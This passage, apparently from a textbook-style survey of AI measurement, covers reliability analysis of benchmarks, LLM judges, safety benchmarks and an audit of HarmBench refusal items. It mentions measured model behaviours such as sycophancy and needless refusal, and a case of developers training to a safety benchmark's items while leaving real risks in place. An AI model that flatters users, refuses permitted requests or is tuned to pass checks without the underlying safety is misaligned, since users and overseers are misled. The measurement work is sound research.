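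Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a similar problem in real data. They asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons that expert observers had already rated. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts. Keeping only the ratings on which several models were unanimous often weakened the relationship between the ratings and how much the pupils learned. Measures of learning are noisy, so even good ratings can be expected to be only weakly related to them, but noise alone does not explain why the models agreed so closely with each other.

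A G study of a single judge is also limited because it has no separate component for the judge's errors. Zhu demonstrated this with KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for right-or-wrong scores. KR-20 was 0.522 when calculated from the judge's verdicts on the science answers and 0.523 from the correct verdicts, although 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. To learn about the judge, a researcher has to compare it with correct marks or vary the judge or its instructions. Zhu's comparison with correct marks showed that the judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from answers and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were there.

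### Sources of variation on a leaderboard

Generalizability theory can also show how scores vary across a whole leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues applied it to the leaderboard they had used for their confirmatory factor analysis, taking each model's score on each of six benchmarks. They divided the variance in scores by benchmark, contributor (mainly the account that submitted the model), architecture (the base design and its generation) and deployment type (such as chat-tuned or merged). The intervals come from a second, Bayesian analysis.

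| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 25% to 79% |
| Contributor | 9% | 3% to 13% |
| Architecture | 4% | 2% to 10% |
| Deployment type | 2% | 0% to 6% |

Combinations of these sources account for another 27%, and 15% remains unexplained. The large share for benchmarks mostly means that some are harder than others. This doesn't make the ranking unreliable, because every model takes all six.

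Contributors accounted for more variance than architectures under each of three ways of grouping the models, although the intervals in the table overlap. Whether this variance is noise depends on what the score is for. Some contributors may have better training data or methods, and a user choosing a finished model wants the score to reflect that. The variance is a nuisance only for someone comparing the underlying architectures.

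The study also examined how reliably scores rise with model size. The slope is the average gain for a tenfold increase in the number of parameters, and its reliability is

slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope across conditions)

The reliability of raw scores was 0.53. The slope of the scaling trend had a standard deviation across benchmarks, architectures and other conditions equal to 94% of its average. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative, so the average trend is a poor predictor of the trend in any particular case.

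For the general factor, the reliability of the slope was 0.97. Hardy and colleagues caution that this figure and the lower one are not directly exchangeable, so the difference does not show that statistical modelling removed the noise. The lower figure includes differences between benchmarks, which alone account for 30% of the variation in slopes. The higher one concerns a single factor, and its formula measures how much the slope varies between random samples of items. It therefore shows that the trend does not depend on which items were sampled, which is a much easier test to pass.

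### What five models can support

A reliability coefficient also depends on how much the tested models differ. In the invented example, the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a researcher gave the same 100 items to models with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the model variance would fall from 0.010 to 0.0025 and G from 0.76 to 0.44, even if the errors stayed the same. Zhu found the same effect in a simulation, where KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with a constant error rate, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

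*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines whether an average over several safety benchmarks reliably measures a model's safety. The study ran six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. The reliability analysis used five of the models, because one had no usable sycophancy results.

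The generalizability coefficient (G) was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The estimated standard deviation of the models' true average safety was about 2.6 percentage points, and the relative standard error was about 4.5 points. Most of this error came from the interaction between models and benchmarks, because a model that did well on one benchmark often did worse on another. With eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected G was 0.51.

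The interval is wide because there were only five models, and collecting more than the 60,112 responses from them would hardly narrow it. Even if a researcher knew each model's average safety exactly, the 95% interval for the variance in the population the models came from would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, assuming normally distributed scores. With 50 independent models, it would run from 0.70 to 1.55 times the estimate.

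Even this interval probably understates the uncertainty. Gringras calculated it by resampling the five models with replacement, which allows only 126 distinct samples, and kept the four benchmarks fixed. The estimate rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, fell to zero on the data before exclusions, and was 0.37 with a method that could include all six models. The projection of 0.51 is based on the same uncertain components, so it can't reliably show how many benchmarks would be enough.

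Gringras concludes that such an average should not decide whether a model is released. That is sensible, because this evidence is too weak to show whether the average is reliable.

Estimates are also imprecise when there are too few judges or prompts. Kishore's estimate of judge severity was 0.077, but with three judges its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. In Hardy and Kim's analysis of the models' errors, the choice of prompt had an estimated share of 2%, with an interval from 0% to 58%. A small estimate from a handful of prompts is poor evidence that prompts do not matter. Kishore recommends using six to ten prompt wordings, since adding them takes little effort.

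### Whether prompts and benchmarks are random samples

Researchers almost never draw prompts, judges or benchmarks at random from a list. To treat any of these facets as random, they have to assume its conditions are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance would make one a better or different measure than another.

This assumption is reasonable for prompts if someone defines the acceptable ones carefully. Messing requires every version to keep the same task, marking criteria, answer format and reasoning level. Kishore suggests varying features such as the order of the instructions and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. If all wordings are nearly identical, the study will underestimate how much prompts matter. A wording that adds a criterion is a different test, and including it will exaggerate the error.

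One of the scaffolds in Gringras's study fails this requirement because it changes the items themselves, not just how the test is given. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the replies. The calls usually didn't receive the answer options, so a multiple-choice question became open-ended. This scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. In a follow-up with five models, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of them and none for the fifth.

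Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variance in individual responses, but that figure is an average over models and benchmarks. On the sycophancy items, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Such opposite effects nearly cancel in the scaffold's main-effect component and appear in the interactions, the components that change a ranking.

Judges can reasonably be treated as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. In Kishore's example, treating the three judges as fixed raises G for the four-prompt design from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is correct only for claims about what those three judges think, not what any competent judge would think.

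The assumption is hardest to defend for benchmarks. Nobody has defined the population of acceptable safety benchmarks, and researchers tend to choose those that are well known or easy to run. The factor studies found that refusing more requests raises scores on some of these benchmarks and lowers them on others. Averaging over more benchmarks of both kinds would give a more stable score, but it would mostly reflect how many of each kind the researcher included.

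A low G across such benchmarks may mean that each one reliably measures a separate ability. In that case, it makes more sense to treat the benchmarks as fixed, report a score for each, and run a separate G study of each one's items, prompts and judges.

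## Combining the methods with expert judgement

Before running a D study, a benchmark builder has to decide which prompts and judges are equally acceptable, and the other methods depend on similar decisions. The methods also affect one another. For example, a few wrong answer keys can distort the ability scale that item response theory produces. A builder using several methods therefore has to plan their order and know which questions need an expert and which they can answer from the data.

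### An order of work for a new benchmark

| Step | What experts decide | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the construct | What the score should cover, what it should leave out and who will use it | Nothing yet |
| 2. Write the items | Topics, formats and the number of items for each | Nothing yet |
| 3. Review the items | Whether each item fits its topic and has a defensible answer | How often independent reviewers agree |
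| 4. Run a pilot | Which models resemble those that the benchmark is for | Every model's answer and score on every item |
| 5. Run item diagnostics | Whether a suspicious item is faulty, and how to repair it | Which items to read first |
| 6. Check dimensionality | Which structures to test, and whether a second ability belongs in the score | How well each structure accounts for the answers |
| 7. Calibrate | Which content a shorter test must keep | Difficulty, discrimination and standard errors |
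| 8. Run a D study | Which prompts and judges are equally acceptable | How many items, prompts and judges the score needs |
| 9. Release | What to publish, what to withhold and which claims the score supports | Scores with their uncertainty |
| 10. Re-check | Whether to repair, replace or retire items | Drift, saturation and signs of leaked answers |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of its textbook, gives the example of a benchmark for summarising documents. The builder defines the construct as the ability to write concise, accurate and coherent summaries that keep the key information. The plan combines five fields, such as news and law, with three document lengths and two genres. Ten documents for each of the 30 combinations would give 300 items. Later statistics cannot make up for a bad plan. For example, if the builder forgets legal documents, correlations among the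 remaining items will not show that they are missing.

Reviewers should answer each item themselves before they see the answer key. The builder can then use low agreement to find instructions to rewrite and items to discuss. Agreement is less useful as a pass mark, because reviewers can agree on a wrong answer or disagree about a good question that is outside their field.

The builder has to plan the D study before the pilot, although its analysis comes later, because the pilot must include some items under several prompts. If 60 models answer all 300 items under one prompt, they produce 18,000 answers. Repeating 50 of those items under five more prompts adds 15,000.

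Item diagnostics should come before calibration. Land and Bikel left items with low item–rest correlations out of their ability estimates so that wrong answer keys would not distort the scale. The dimensionality check should also come before calibration, because a single difficulty scale makes sense only if one ability explains most of the differences between models. In the summarisation example, a factor analysis separates factual accuracy from coherence, and the builder reports a score for each.

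A reworded item is a new item and needs another pilot. The builder should estimate the final test's reliability from answers that were not used to choose its items. Some items do well in a pilot by chance, so reusing the pilot answers that led to their selection would make the test look more reliable than it is.

After a benchmark is released, analysts can check for leaked items with outfit, a statistic from Rasch analysis. For each model, the analyst squares the difference between the model's score on the item and its predicted chance of success, P, and divides by P(1 − P). Outfit is the average of these values over all models and should be close to 1. If a weak model with a predicted chance of 0.05 passes the item, its value is 0.95² / (0.05 × 0.95), or 19. Among 60 models, that one pass raises outfit by about 0.32, enough to take a typical item past the common limit of 1.3. The model may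 have seen the answer in training or guessed it, so someone has to look for the question in public sources and check the model's results on private items of similar difficulty.

### Two published procedures

*PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Fang and Oberski, 2024) compares how psychometricians develop tests with how researchers usually build benchmarks. Both groups start with a purpose and a plan. Psychometricians then pilot the items and analyse the results before they assemble the test. After the real test, they analyse the items again, drop those with zero or negative discrimination from the scores, and document everything in a technical manual. Benchmark builders mostly rely on annotator agreement and an error check.

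GSM8K shows how much an error check can miss. Its builders resolved the disagreements they found between annotators and reported an error rate below 2%. Later estimates of its faulty items range from about 5% to 8.8%, partly because they also count ambiguous wording. Nguyen and colleagues add that GSM8K does not follow a curriculum and covers algebra but not geometry or data. The GSM8K paper also omits the pilot results and agreement statistics that an outsider would need to check the work.

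The researchers' procedure, PATCH, starts from a test that psychometricians have already validated on people. To demonstrate it, they used 88 mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, an international study of eighth-grade pupils in 56 countries and regions. GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision answered the items under 11 versions of the instructions. The researchers then estimated each model's ability from item parameters calibrated on the pupils.

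GPT-4 with Vision came first whether the researchers used the percentage correct or estimated ability. Its confidence interval overlapped with that of South Korea, the next best, when they used estimated ability but not when they used the percentage. Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The researchers combined the 11 estimates by weighting each according to its precision, but all of them came from the same 88 items. A formula that treated them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √11, or about 3.3.

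The item parameters estimated from pupils' answers may not apply to language models either, because a question that is hard for a 14-year-old may be easy for a model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may solve the items differently. PATCH is therefore most useful for comparing a model with a known group of people. A benchmark that ranks models against each other still needs a pilot on models. Few existing tests are suitable for PATCH, since the builder needs both the questions and the human results, and testing companies rarely publish them.

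Stanford AIMS Lab's full textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, ends with a checklist that covers nearly all the steps in the table. The checklist is especially thorough on reporting, with items for confidence intervals, a reliability coefficient and a list of known threats to validity. It also includes a warning that two models may not really differ if their scores overlap within two standard errors of measurement.

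The checklist is less careful about the order of work. It puts calibration before item screening, and its instruction to "remove or revise" misfitting items comes before a separate entry on checking for wrong keys and ambiguous wording. A builder who followed the list in order could delete an item before anyone had read it. The chapter on reliability is more helpful because it treats a negative correlation as a sign of a wrong key, an ambiguity or a grading fault, all of which someone can check for.

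### When reviewers and statistics disagree

If two reviewers approve an item and agree on its answer, but its item–rest correlation is negative, the builder should first read the strongest models' answers. If most of these models gave the same answer and it differs from the key, two new reviewers should solve the item without seeing the key. If the new reviewers agree with the models, the builder can correct the key and rescore the existing answers. If the models gave the right answer but were marked wrong, the builder should fix the grader.

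If the key and the grader are both sound, the negative correlation may be due to chance or to a second ability. The builder should keep the item, test it on new models and see whether other items on the same topic behave similarly. Even with good statistics, automatically deleting flagged items would discard useful ones. In the best result that Truong and colleagues report, 42 of 50 flagged items were faulty, so deleting all 50 would have removed eight sound items, as well as questions that needed only a new key.

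The opposite conflict arises when reviewers disagree about an item that discriminates well. Suppose the question is "What is the largest desert on Earth?" and the key is Antarctica. One reviewer agrees, and the other says the Sahara, because most people think of deserts as hot. Stronger models tend to know the technical definition, so the item separates them well from weaker ones. This high discrimination shows only that stronger models tend to choose Antarctica, not that it is the only defensible answer.

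The builder should ask both reviewers for their reasons. Here the builder should add "counting polar deserts" to the question. The new version may discriminate less, because some of the original item's discrimination came from guessing which definition the question writer meant. That loss is acceptable in a geography test. If the reviewers disagree because neither knows the subject well enough, the builder needs a specialist. If both answers remain defensible, the answer key should include both.

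When every model fails an item, the item's correlations are undefined, so the builder needs another way to show that it can be solved. An expert should attempt the item with the same information and tools as the models, and submit the answer to the grader in the format that the models must use. Using the same format matters because it can rule out the answer in the key, as it did for the bAbI items with two-step routes.

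If the item passes both checks, it should stay. It does not affect the current ranking, and it gives future models room to improve. The builder should leave it out of the calibration, because its difficulty has no finite estimate, and try it again on each new generation of models.

A safety item that nearly every model passes also has little or no discrimination, but its purpose may be to catch the rare model that fails. Even if 60 independent models all pass, the failure rate among such models could still be 5%, because at that rate all 60 would pass about 5% of the time. Rare failures by a single model are also easy to miss. A model that gives an unsafe answer on average once in 200 attempts has a 0.5% chance of doing so in one run and a 63% chance of at least one unsafe answer in 200 runs.

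The builder should keep such an item, run it repeatedly and report failures separately instead of averaging them into a ranking. The textbook's checklist recommends retiring or extending a benchmark once the top models all score above 95%. This suits a ranking, but a safety benchmark can remain useful as a minimum requirement. Experts also have to consider why the models pass. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a safety benchmark that regulators come to rely on, so developers train for its items and leave the underlying risks in place. New private items on the same risks would help show whether this has happened.

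### What a purely statistical rule removes

The damage from automatic deletion is hard to see because most statistics improve. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has ten algebra items and five geometry items, and that items correlate at 0.4 within a topic and at 0.05 across topics.

| Version | Cronbach's alpha | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 items | 0.82 | Algebra and geometry |
| After deleting the five items with the lowest item–rest correlations | 0.87 | Algebra |

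The five geometry items have item–rest correlations of 0.27, compared with 0.52 for the algebra items, so the rule deletes them. A shorter test is usually less reliable, but here reliability rises because the remaining items are more alike. In an extreme example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a test made of 1,000 copies of one easy question would have very high internal consistency and almost no validity.

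Whether the geometry items belong depends only on how the construct is defined. They are necessary if the score is meant to measure mathematics, but including them was a mistake if it is meant to measure algebra.

### An audit of HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, a 2026 audit, applies several of these methods to the HELM Safety benchmark, a leaderboard that combines five datasets into a single average. Four of the five seem to measure whether models decline dangerous requests. The researchers call this tendency harmful refusal and ask whether the data support a single score for it. They chose the construct themselves, and HELM's developers do not use the term.

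The leaderboard listed 87 models, and the researchers kept the 81 that had results for every item. The newest of these models dates from November 2025. Two language models had scored every answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

The average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the four datasets, so too few answers varied to analyse individual items. These datasets might still separate weaker models, and they can reveal a model that fails unusually often. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, was left to analyse. Its 398 usable items consisted of 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

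The researchers first compared the eigenvalues of the item correlation matrix with those from random data that had the same pass rates. Several exceeded the random ones, which they took as evidence that the items measure more than one dimension. This check is weak by itself, because differences in difficulty between right-or-wrong items can also produce extra factors.

### One dimension or several

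A stronger test is whether extra dimensions help predict answers that the statistical model has not seen. The researchers held back a random 20% of the answers, fitted each structure to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They measured the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the statistical model assigned to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better, and always predicting the overall pass rate of 0.67 would give about 0.63.

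| Structure | Formula | Dimensions | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ability | Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Single ability | Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Single ability | Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory | Two-parameter | 2 | 0.287 |
| Exploratory | Two-parameter | 3 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.285 |
| Confirmatory, by type of request | Rasch | 3 | 0.263 |
| Confirmatory, by type of request | Two-parameter | 3 | 0.258 |
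| Confirmatory, by subject | Two-parameter | 7 | 0.255 |

The categories in the confirmatory structures came from HarmBench's builders. The structure based on seven subjects predicted answers slightly better than the one based on three types of request, but needed more parameters. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* therefore prefers the three types, but does not claim that three is the true number of abilities.

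The two-parameter formula includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training answers at least as well. However, the published fit statistics imply a training loss of about 0.47 for the two-parameter formula and 0.31 for the Rasch model. Either the program stopped before reaching the best fit or its prior assumptions kept the estimates away from it. The result of 0.470 therefore does not show how well a model with a single ability can perform.

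The exploratory results have the same problem. The three-dimensional exploratory structure contains the confirmatory one as a special case, so it should have fitted the training answers at least as well, but it fitted them slightly worse. That the confirmatory structures did better than the exploratory ones is therefore poor evidence that the builders' categories are the best way to divide the items.

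The evidence against a single ability does not depend on these faulty fits. Within the simple Rasch model, moving from one dimension to three reduced the loss from 0.330 to 0.263. The main comparison also avoids the problem because it compared the three types of request with the best single-ability result (0.322), and the three types did better in all five splits. A useful further check would be to assign the items to three groups at random, as Hardy and colleagues did with whole benchmarks, and see how much of the gain remains.

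Most of the gain seems to come from the copyright items. The factors for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright factor correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Without the copyright items, using two dimensions instead of one reduced the loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, though the improvement appeared in all five splits. Combining direct and contextual requests into one score would therefore lose much less information than combining all three.

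The researchers suggest that models reproduce protected text mainly because they memorised it in training, whereas declining a dangerous request depends on a learned tendency to refuse. This is plausible, and BenchMIRT also found that HarmBench's copyright items measure something different from the rest. But the audit did not measure memorisation, so the explanation is untested. Reading the models' answers to the copyright items would help separate refusals from failed attempts to recall the text.

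### OpenAI and Anthropic models

The researchers also looked for differential item functioning between developers. They required at least eight models per developer, and only OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough. The two developers' models had similar average pass rates, at 0.866 and 0.889 respectively.

The researchers divided the models into three bands of estimated ability and applied the Mantel–Haenszel method. Using a 5% cut-off for each item, they flagged 94 of the 398 items, when about 20 would be expected by chance. They then used a stricter cut-off that allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm across all items.

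| Basis for matching models | Items flagged, Mantel–Haenszel | Items flagged, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Overall HarmBench ability | 13 | 17 |
| Ability on the same type of request | 1 | 2 |

One explanation is that the overall score mixes abilities. Two models can have the same total because one does better on direct requests and the other on copyright, and single items then appear to favour one developer. Matching models within each type of request removes this effect. However, it can hide a real difference between developers, because an advantage on all the copyright items would look like higher copyright ability.

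Poor matching may also have contributed to the 13 flags. The comparison depends on a good estimate of each model's overall ability, but the one-dimensional, two-parameter formula fitted badly. If the researchers matched the models on that formula's estimates, some models in the same band may have differed in ability.

In a second comparison, the average pass rate was 0.776 for 48 closed models and 0.507 for 33 open ones, but no item passed the strict cut-off.

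The audit can't establish whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models generally differ on particular kinds of request, because the groups are too small and the entries within them are too closely related. Two of the 11 Anthropic entries, for example, are versions of other entries with extended thinking switched on.

The audit also can't separate the models' behaviour from the judges' opinions. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring program or with a more lenient definition of a pass, either of which might change the structure. The held-out answers came from the same models and items as the training answers, so the results do not show that the three types would remain distinct in newer models.

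*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* concludes that it could not find the construct in HELM Safety. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that HarmBench's total score does not isolate it. A tendency to refuse harmful requests may well exist and account for most of the differences on direct requests. A builder could test this by scoring those requests separately and comparing the results with those from new items written for the same construct.

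### Whether builders should publish item-level results

The HarmBench audit was possible because HELM publishes each model's score on every item. With only overall averages, nobody outside the project could have discovered that the copyright items behave differently. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that builders and evaluators should publish these item-level scores by default, whenever law and ethics allow.

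The proposal comes with OpenEval, a public repository meant to show that this is practical. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, an average of about 67 responses per item. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some datasets have enough for item diagnostics and others have far too few.

OpenEval stores the original item separately from the prompt that the model received, along with the model's settings, response and scores. These details matter when reviewers and statistics disagree. A reviewer needs the response text to find a grader that rejects a correct answer, and the exact prompt to find an instruction that conflicts with the answer key.

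One objection is that publication makes contamination worse, because developers may train on the released questions, deliberately or by accident. The paper argues that developers can't filter benchmark questions out of their training data unless they know what the questions are. Published responses also help outsiders investigate suspected contamination. For benchmarks at greater risk, the paper suggests withholding some items, giving access only to registered researchers or delaying publication for a fixed period.

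The argument about filtering is persuasive for developers who want to avoid contamination, but filtering offers no protection against those who don't. The proposed safeguards are more convincing, although the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well they would work. Comparing scores on public and withheld items also requires the two sets to be equally difficult. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty could look like contamination.

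A builder can publish the response matrix immediately, with anonymous item numbers, and withhold the questions. Item–rest correlations, factor analysis and item response theory need only this matrix, so outsiders could find suspicious items and ask the builder to check them. Judging the items requires their text and the key, so registered experts would still need access to both. Withholding the key while publishing the models' answers would give little protection, because the answer that most strong models share is usually correct.

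The other objection is the extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they don't need to run the models again, but they have to convert, check and upload the files. A shared format and conversion software reduce this work. Combining results from many groups takes more work and money, since someone has to coordinate contributors, correct errors and pay for storage. OpenEval spreads this work and expense across its users and, as the paper acknowledges, will need continuing funds.
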